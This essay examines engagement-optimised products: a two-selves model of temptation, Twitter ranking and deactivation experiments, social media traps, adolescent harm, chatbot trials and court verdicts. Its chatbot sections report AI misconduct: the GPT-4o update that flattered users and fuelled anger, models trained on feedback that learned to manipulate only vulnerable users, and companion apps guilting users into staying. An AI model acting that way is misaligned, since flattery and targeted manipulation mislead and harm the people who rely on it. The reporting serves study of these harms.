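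A company that takes heavy use as a sign that its users are happy can be wrong, even if it only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may have been unable to stop eating them and hoped the host would take the bowl away. If they had finished a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without this worry.

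In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts to what is on the screen and, if it is tempting enough, goes straight to the next item. Let *v* be the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, and *W* the value of what she could have done with the time. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. An item tempts the impulsive self with probability *p*, which they call "moreishness".

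A session has two parts. While the thoughtful self still wants more, she watches an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self keeps her there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Therefore

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

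If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose the items are videos, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the second version from the fourth. Both doubled the number of videos, but one also doubled the benefit while the other reduced it to zero. If the platform makes its videos even slightly more tempting, she quits, and session length falls to zero after growing steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, engagement is always highest at the point where the user gains nothing.

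Temptation isn't always bad, because a video that is hard to turn off may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each video's value rises with its pull, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The user is then best off at *p* = 0.5, where she watches five videos for a benefit of 5. Increasing *p* to that point helps her and lengthens her sessions. Beyond it, her sessions keep growing but her benefit shrinks, until at about *p* = 0.88 she watches 11.5 videos and gains nothing. The same kind of change, with the same rise in engagement, could therefore improve the app one year and make it worse the next.

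Replacing advertising with another source of income would not be enough to solve the problem, because the platform in this model has good intentions. A charity that judged its videos by how long people watched would make the same mistake. The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out habits that build up over months and assumes that the thoughtful self can predict how much a visit will be worth.

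### What Twitter's ranking selected

The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not that they do on any real platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this divergence on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged what its author was feeling, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

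The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than 68 percent of chronological ones.

| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
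| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets that the ranking selected were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other side and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side. Milli and colleagues found similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content.

For tweets in general, the ranking did slightly better than a chronological feed at giving people what they said they wanted, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. But it chose political tweets that people wanted less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back.

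They then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and insults against the reader's own side. Insults aimed at the other side were about as common as before. A feed that matches what people say they want may therefore still be bad for the people it insults. Choosing the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets largely solved this problem. But with only twenty tweets to choose from, the test is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

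The study covers a single point in time, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system. It is good evidence that what users engaged with differed from what they said they wanted on one large platform, but much weaker evidence of how large that difference is today.

Other researchers have asked people about broader values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) introduces a browser extension that re-ranks tweets by the values each user rates highest in a questionnaire. The extension only reorders tweets from the engagement feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined people. The study concludes that ranking by stated preference is a promising complement to ranking by engagement.

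### What happened when platforms used other signals

Platforms can reply that this kind of gap is bad for business because users who regret their visits eventually leave. The two-selves model partly supports this if users differ. A busier user, whose time is worth 1.5 instead of 1, would quit the original app once *p* passed 0.57, while the first user would stay until *p* reached 0.8. A company that tracked return visits would see busy users leave long before everyone else.

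Some published tests fit this argument. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users, with about 0.4 percent more views, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks but had recovered and begun to grow within three months. In both cases, a test of a week or two could have favoured the worse ranking. The evidence comes from company statements and leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues collected, so it may not be typical of what platforms find.

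Platforms can also ask a small random sample of people a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the formula. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the nurse would say yes to the holiday photos and a 20 percent chance that she would say yes to the insult. With a weight of 2 on that answer, the photos would score 1.88 and rank above the insult, which would score 1.65. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. But one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explained about 4 percent of the variation. People can also give quite different answers depending on whether they are asked if they like a post or if it is "good for the world".

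In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys increase retention, though several platforms said in the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with it. Meta had already said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that survey responses informed some of its predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) claims that a survey-trained model for short videos raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. The survey asks viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that the match with users' interests rose from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent, but trade reports disagree about the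 second figure. A high rating also doesn't show that the viewer wanted to be watching, since a video can match her interests when she would rather be asleep.

Another approach is to look for behaviour that takes some intention. Pinterest changed its ranking to favour pictures that people would save and later return to, and tested the change for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on saved pictures during return visits rose by about 1 to 1.4 percent, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). Going back to a saved recipe is better evidence of value than pausing over an insult, though the platform is still inferring value from behaviour.

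Letting users choose their own settings has had less effect, because few of them do. Meta found that 0.72 percent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on themselves. When Meta turned it on for them, 35 percent left it on. Leaving a setting alone is therefore weak evidence that someone approves of it.

Ranking by time alone isn't an obvious improvement either. The 2020 experiment with mostly chronological feeds increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, because the ordinary ranking also used quality signals.

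*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, which independent researchers ran during the 2024 American election. Over six months, they randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to an unchanged feed or to one of five alternatives, delivered through a browser extension. For example, one alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much attention. But users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing did not measurably change. The study can't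 show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, and people who post for a living adapted to the new ranking.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A developer can train a chatbot on users' reactions in much the same way as a system that ranks a feed. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weights on the signals matter as much as they do in a feed. Suppose a man asks whether to leave his job to start a business that will probably fail. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has nine-tenths of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

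On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

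Before the launch, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for this kind of excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, and it gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's account describes a mistake, and nothing in it suggests a plan to keep people chatting for longer.

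Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond one faulty update. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human respondents did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so choosing models by either approval or retention would have favoured the sycophantic one.

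Average results can hide serious harm to a few users. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only a few of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify and manipulate those few while behaving well with the rest. Simulated users may not resemble real ones, but there were later reports of harm to some real users. Georgetown Law published its *Tech Brief* on sycophancy in response to a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Such cases show that serious harm can happen, but they don't establish how common it is.

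### When an engagement-optimised product becomes human-antagonistic

Optimisation pushes a product towards whatever raises the chosen measure, which may be something users want. A language-learning app that tries hundreds of exercises and keeps the ones that bring people back may end up with better exercises. This becomes a problem when the most engaging content is content that people value less, and the company either can't see the difference or profits from ignoring it. For example, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

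A product can get worse for its user without becoming human-antagonistic. In the two-selves model, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 cut the user's benefit from 4 to 3. She has good reason to object to the change but would still endorse her visits on reflection. For the product to be human-antagonistic towards her, the benefit has to fall below zero, and by then a user who predicts it correctly will already have left. So something must also keep her from making that prediction or acting on it. If she expects *p* to be 0.5 when it is really 0.9, she opens the app expecting a benefit of 3 and ends up with a loss of 5. Or a notification may prompt the impulsive self to open the app before the thoughtful self has considered it.

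Friends can also keep a user on a platform. If everyone she knows arranges their social life there, staying may be her best choice, even though all of them would be happier if they left together. Her position is like that of the trading firm that bought a data link because its rival was buying one, except that here the platform gains from the whole group staying.

A product can also be human-antagonistic while its users are content. Someone may enjoy a feed of insults against the other party and endorse it on reflection, but the people it insults, and anyone who lives with the resulting hostility, never agreed to it. Such a product is human-antagonistic if the harm to them is greater than what the user and the platform gain.

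Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feed with many diet videos may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. If such a feed gives 99 users a benefit of 1 each and does 50 units of harm to the hundredth, the average effect is still positive, and a company that looks only at averages will keep it.

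## Whether engagement-optimised products leave their users better off

The typical Facebook user would want about $40 to $50 to stay off it for a month, yet people who do stay off report feeling slightly better. These results are compatible because the price reflects everything people expect to lose, such as news and invitations, while a mood survey measures only how they felt. Neither result shows what would happen if their friends left at the same time.

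### The price of a month without Facebook

A free service has no price from which to calculate consumer surplus, so economists offer people money to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked each person in a representative sample of US Facebook users whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for one sum between $1 and $1,000. The sum that half of users would accept is the median value of a month's access. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook.

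The median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error, $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, overlap so much that the fall may be due to chance. Since users pay nothing for Facebook, the whole sum is consumer surplus, worth about $580 a year at the 2016 figure. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money, which suggests that they took the question seriously. *How much is social media worth* also found a high value, using auctions in which people bid for the payment they would need to give up Facebook. The average user wanted more than $1,000 for a year, but a few people who ask for very large sums raise the average above the median.

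Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked a much larger sample of American internet users about categories of service, collecting 64,940 answers over the two years. In 2017 the median person wanted $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media. These choices were hypothetical, and the amounts don't fit well with the Facebook experiment, where twelve months of Facebook alone comes to more than $322 at either year's price. Part of the gap arises because the larger survey included people who don't use social media. The ranking of the categories is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

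A later study by Brynjolfsson and others, which Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, ranked ten services by how unwilling people were to give them up for a month. Google Search came first, followed by YouTube and Google Maps, with Facebook in the middle and Twitter and Snapchat at the bottom. Meta, which owns Facebook, was a partner in the study. In the 2019 paper's laboratory experiment with European students, the median amount students required to give up WhatsApp for a month was €536, compared with €97 for Facebook, €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter. WhatsApp carried no advertising and had no ranked feed to hold people's attention. The students valued it because they used it to organise their lives with family and friends.

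This is good evidence that people expect to miss these services. It's weaker evidence that the services are good for them, because a dependent smoker would also want a lot of money to stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out harm to other people, harm to users' health that they don't fully recognise, and the difficulty of leaving. People also name much smaller sums when asked what they would pay for a free service than when asked what they would accept to give it up, perhaps partly because they object to the idea of paying.

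### What happened to people who stopped

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The main comparison covered 1,661 people who had said they would do so for $102 or less, and the researchers randomly chose which of them received the offer. Those who deactivated watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised, and their score on an index of wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

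After a month away from Facebook, participants in the experiment used it less than before and wanted less money to give it up again. They may have found life without Facebook better than they had expected, which would mean that the prices they first asked for overstated its value. But the month away may also have weakened their habit of using it. Someone who loses the taste for coffee values it less, but this doesn't show that she was wrong to enjoy it before.

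A much larger study followed in 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Both groups deactivated for that first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

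At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If the scores followed a bell curve, either change would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions designed to make people feel better improve mood by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect.

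The Instagram result is less certain. It was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested. An analysis they had not planned in advance suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Averages over all users could therefore hide a larger effect on young women, but a pattern found by searching through subgroups needs confirmation.

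Phone records from some participants showed that most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps. For Instagram, the experiment therefore compared one app with others and provides little evidence about replacing screen time with time with friends. If the replacement apps were just as bad for people's mood, the experiment would show no benefit from leaving one app, even if leaving all of them would help a lot.

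The study also excluded people who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, and these may be the most satisfied users or the most dependent. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and the weeks before a bitter election were not typical. Meta's researchers took part, but the independent academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and the text. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), which covers the political results, reports effects on polarisation close to zero, unlike the 2018 experiment.

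People may therefore have demanded money to give up something that slightly worsened their mood. They may have misjudged its effect on them, or they may have cared about things that the mood questions don't cover. For example, a parent who learns about school events on Facebook has a reason to stay even if seeing posts about other people's holidays makes her a little sadder.

### Use that people would rather avoid

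An app can benefit a user even if she spends more time on it than she wants to. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, estimates how much of people's screen time is more than they want, using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American Android users. An app on the participants' phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

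Heavy use can come from habit or from lack of self-control. If a person has a habit, using the app today makes her want it more tomorrow. This alone does her no harm if she foresees it, as the smokers in Becker and Murphy's theory do. If she lacks self-control, she uses the app more than she had planned and wishes she hadn't. Researchers can't tell the two apart from records of daily use, so the experiment used a different test for each.

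To test whether use was a habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had been offered no payment, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Since the payments had ended, the weeks of lower use must have weakened a habit. People also cut down less before the payments began than they would have if they had foreseen the effect on their habits, which counts against the rational theory.

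To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another group a tool for limiting their future use. Like the savings account for Philippine smokers, it was useful only to people who expected to give in to temptation. Access to it reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid these people to use less, so by their own judgement they had been overusing the apps.

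Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put both results into an economic model and estimated that lack of self-control causes 31 percent of social media use. The figure is higher than 16 percent partly because habit and lack of self-control reinforce each other. An extra half hour tonight strengthens the habit, which makes the apps harder to resist tomorrow. For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, 31 percent is about 46 minutes.

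The estimate depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers willing to let researchers track their phones during the first months of the pandemic. The estimate also doesn't imply that the apps leave people worse off overall. For example, the user in the two-selves model wants four videos, each worth twice the time it takes to watch. If 31 percent of her viewing is unwanted, she watches about 5.8 videos. Measured in the time one video takes, she gains 4 from the videos she wanted and loses 1.8 on the rest, so she is 2.2 better off than if she had never opened the app. In this example, the app would harm her only if more than 50 percent of her viewing were unwanted.

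### When others' use keeps people on a platform

The experiments so far changed one person's access while almost everyone she knew stayed online. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also asked American college students what it would be worth to them if everyone on their campus left the platform.

The main samples were 371 TikTok users, 336 students who didn't use TikTok and 235 Instagram users. The researchers first asked each user how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They found this price by offering a series of choices. For example, a student who accepted $100, refused $40 and accepted $60 had a price between $40 and $60, which they recorded as $50. A computer had separately chosen an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive that offer if it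 was above her price. It was therefore in each student's interest to answer honestly, because a student who would quit for $50 but demanded $90 might miss a $70 offer that she would have been happy to take.

In the second step, the researchers described a possible campus-wide study, which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students. They asked each student how much money she would want to deactivate her account if all the other participating students had also received an offer to deactivate theirs.

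In the third step, the student chose whether to switch off the accounts of all participating students, including her own, or leave them all on. She would receive no money either way. If she preferred to switch them off, the researchers offered her money to leave them on. A student who turned down $40 but accepted $60 was in effect willing to pay about $50 for four weeks in which nobody on campus used the platform. If the student whose choice counted went back to the platform early, the deactivation would end for everyone and she would lose her payment.

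| Four weeks without the platform for | Average value to TikTok users | Average value to Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Herself alone | $55 | $47 |
| Herself, when other students have received an offer to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students, including herself | −$24 | −$6 |

The first two rows show how much users would need to be paid to quit. The negative amounts in the last row mean that users would pay for the shutdown. TikTok therefore gives its average user a surplus of $55 by the usual measure but leaves her $24 worse off by the other.

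Both can be true because the two measures use different starting points. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 when everyone uses it. If she alone gave it up, she would lose another $55 and be at −$79, because she would miss what her friends were sharing and talking about. So she stays, and a researcher who asks only how much she would need to be paid to quit alone records a gain of $55. The usual measure counts life without the product as zero, even though other people's use has made it much worse in this case.

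Students who didn't use TikTok would pay even more to see it gone, an average of $65. *Product market traps in social media*, a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports an average value of −$43 across users and non-users. That average gives too much weight to non-users, who made up almost half of the final sample but only a third of the students who began the survey. Many users dropped out because they would not take part in a deactivation study. With two-thirds users and one-third non-users, the average would be about −$38.

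Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. If the averages are right, TikTok was human-antagonistic on these campuses, because the company gained while its average user lost.

The results are less conclusive for Instagram. The median Instagram user still valued the platform at $10 in the third step, and only 46 percent would have paid to switch it off, compared with 60 percent of TikTok users. But when the researchers asked a simpler question, whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57 percent of Instagram users said yes and only 33 percent of TikTok users did. The estimated size of the trap therefore depends heavily on the question asked. Perhaps many students would enjoy a month's break from TikTok on campus but wouldn't want to lose it forever.

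The researchers never ran a campus-wide deactivation, because they didn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. Participants in the Instagram survey had put the chance of reaching that threshold at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely didn't value Instagram more. But any one student's choice was very unlikely to count, so the answers are closer to survey responses than to market choices. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably liked the platforms more, though even among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent would have preferred a world without Instagram.

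Students might also have wanted to switch off TikTok because they dislike technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with 272 users of map apps, which create little pressure to join. They placed a large positive value on having the apps, so the procedure doesn't automatically produce negative numbers. The result doesn't rule out a dislike of social media in particular.

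The second row of the table suggests that an agreement to quit would be fragile. Even when other students were also receiving offers to leave, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to quit. She would like everyone to leave but would rather stay herself, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss taxes, restrictions on children's use and voluntary coordination, but think their findings particularly support limits on features that put non-users at a disadvantage. For example, a platform that hides posts from anyone who isn't logged in may gain members without improving its product.

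### The dispute over adolescents

None of these experiments tested children, who have been at the centre of the public argument. Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argued that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers in the early 2010s. He cites the timing of the rise, and the fact that it appeared in several countries and was larger among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to social media rather than the reverse.

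Many researchers have tried to answer the question with correlations. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing. But a small correlation in a whole population doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority, and broad measures of screen time combine homework with watching beauty videos.

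Following the same children over time can help show which change comes first, but such studies disagree. Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. They reported in 2025 that when children used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later emotional problems. Both studies relied on children's own reports of their use, and in either study something else in a child's life could have changed first.

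The best-known natural experiment comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared the change in students' mental health when Facebook reached their college with the change at colleges it reached at other times. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This result includes the effects on students who never joined and of everyone joining together, which the individual deactivation trials can't detect. But college students are older than the teenagers at issue, and Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at that time. A ranking algorithm therefore can't have caused the harm.

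In a natural experiment in Spain, Esther Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found that the spread of fast fibre internet increased hospital admissions for mental health problems among adolescent girls but not boys. This is evidence that something about life online can harm girls, though fibre brought games, videos and much else as well as social media.

Trials in which people cut down on social media don't settle the question either. In a 2024 review, Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that the review mixed experiments lasting several weeks with breaks of a day or less. A heavy user may miss the app on the first day but feel better by the third week. In Haidt and Rausch's own analysis, the longer experiments showed benefits. Their objection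 is reasonable, but they chose how to divide the experiments after seeing the results. Another limitation of the experiments is that most participants were young adults.

A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the field in 2023 and concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee found that social media could harm some young people and help others, for instance an isolated gay teenager who finds friends online. Later evidence makes it plausible that social media does a small amount of harm on average and more to some girls. Little evidence supports the claim that it explains most of the decline in young people's mental health. One index of young people's emotional state, which Allcott and colleagues cite for comparison, worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the improvement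 from leaving Instagram in their trial.

Bans may produce better evidence. Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, and in March 2026 Britain was running a pilot of a similar restriction, according to The News International's *Addictive by design*. If enough children comply, researchers could study whole groups of friends who left together. But a ban's effect will be hard to separate from other changes in a country where every child faces the same rule, and many children will probably find a way around it.

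### Trials of chatbots

Researchers have begun to run similar trials on chatbots. In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT, working with OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The groups differed in how the chatbot communicated (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and in what people discussed with it (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked).

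Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users. In every version, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

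In a later study, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, then ran trials with 3,532 people in total. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the more relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek an AI companion in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that a chatbot can increase people's desire to return without increasing their enjoyment, as the much more tempting app does in the two-selves model. Four weeks is too short to show whether the attachment lasts or does harm.

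Some companion apps already exploit this difference. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In about four in ten cases, the reply used guilt, a hint of something left unsaid or another tactic to keep the user from leaving. In experiments, such replies led to as much as 14 times more activity after the goodbye, which the company would record only as higher engagement. People stayed mostly because they felt curious or angry rather than because they enjoyed the conversation.

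A chatbot designed as treatment did much better. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used it for four weeks while the others waited. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, significantly more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and people on a waiting list may do worse than people who receive some other form of attention. Still, the trial suggests that talking to a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, and that the effect depends on what the developer is trying to achieve.

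### What courts and regulators have found

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the injuries of a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury voted 10–2 for her on every count and treated infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations as a design defect, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction*. (This was a civil case, despite the word "guilty" in the headline.) The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70 percent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

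Her lawyers relied partly on Meta's own documents. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that one described 11-year-olds as four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. Meta argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court could still reverse the verdict.

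The jury had to decide whether two companies were legally responsible for one woman's injuries. It had no reason to weigh those injuries against what other users gained, so the verdict does not measure the products' overall effect on welfare. If a feed of diet videos harmed one user in 100, a jury could rightly find the company liable to her whether or not the other 99 gained more in total than she lost. K.G.M. was also not a randomly selected user, since the court chose her case as a test for more than 2,000 others. The documents and testimony are better evidence of what the companies knew and intended than of how many people their products harm.

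The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. According to IBTimes UK, the jurors concluded that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. That case provides even less evidence about addictive design, because much of it concerned predators.

Other courts and regulators have addressed the design itself without requiring proof that it injured a particular user. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld most of a California law that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors. The court was deciding whether the law violated free speech, and did not have to find that such feeds make children worse off. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations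 broke the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users' wellbeing, and the Commission thought TikTok had done too little of either. TikTok could contest that view before any final decision, which might bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

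## How much the business of engagement has grown

American spending on internet advertising has almost tripled since 2018. Time spent on social media has grown far more slowly and may have peaked. People now watch strangers' videos for much of the time they used to spend on their friends' posts.

Revenue can rise without any increase in use, because it also depends on how many advertisements people see and what advertisers pay for them. If users spend 100 million hours a month on a platform and see 40 advertisements an hour, at half a cent each, the platform earns $20 million. If it shows 50 an hour and charges 0.6 cents each, it earns $30 million from the same hours. Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025 because it showed 12 percent more advertisements and charged 9 percent more for each. Meta doesn't say how much of the increase in advertisements came from longer use.

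Platforms can add advertisements without losing many users. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta does not hold a monopoly. The ruling describes an experiment in which Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7 percent more time on the platform. In Europe, Meta has to offer versions without advertising for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, and fewer than one user in 10,000 has paid for them.

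### What advertisers spend

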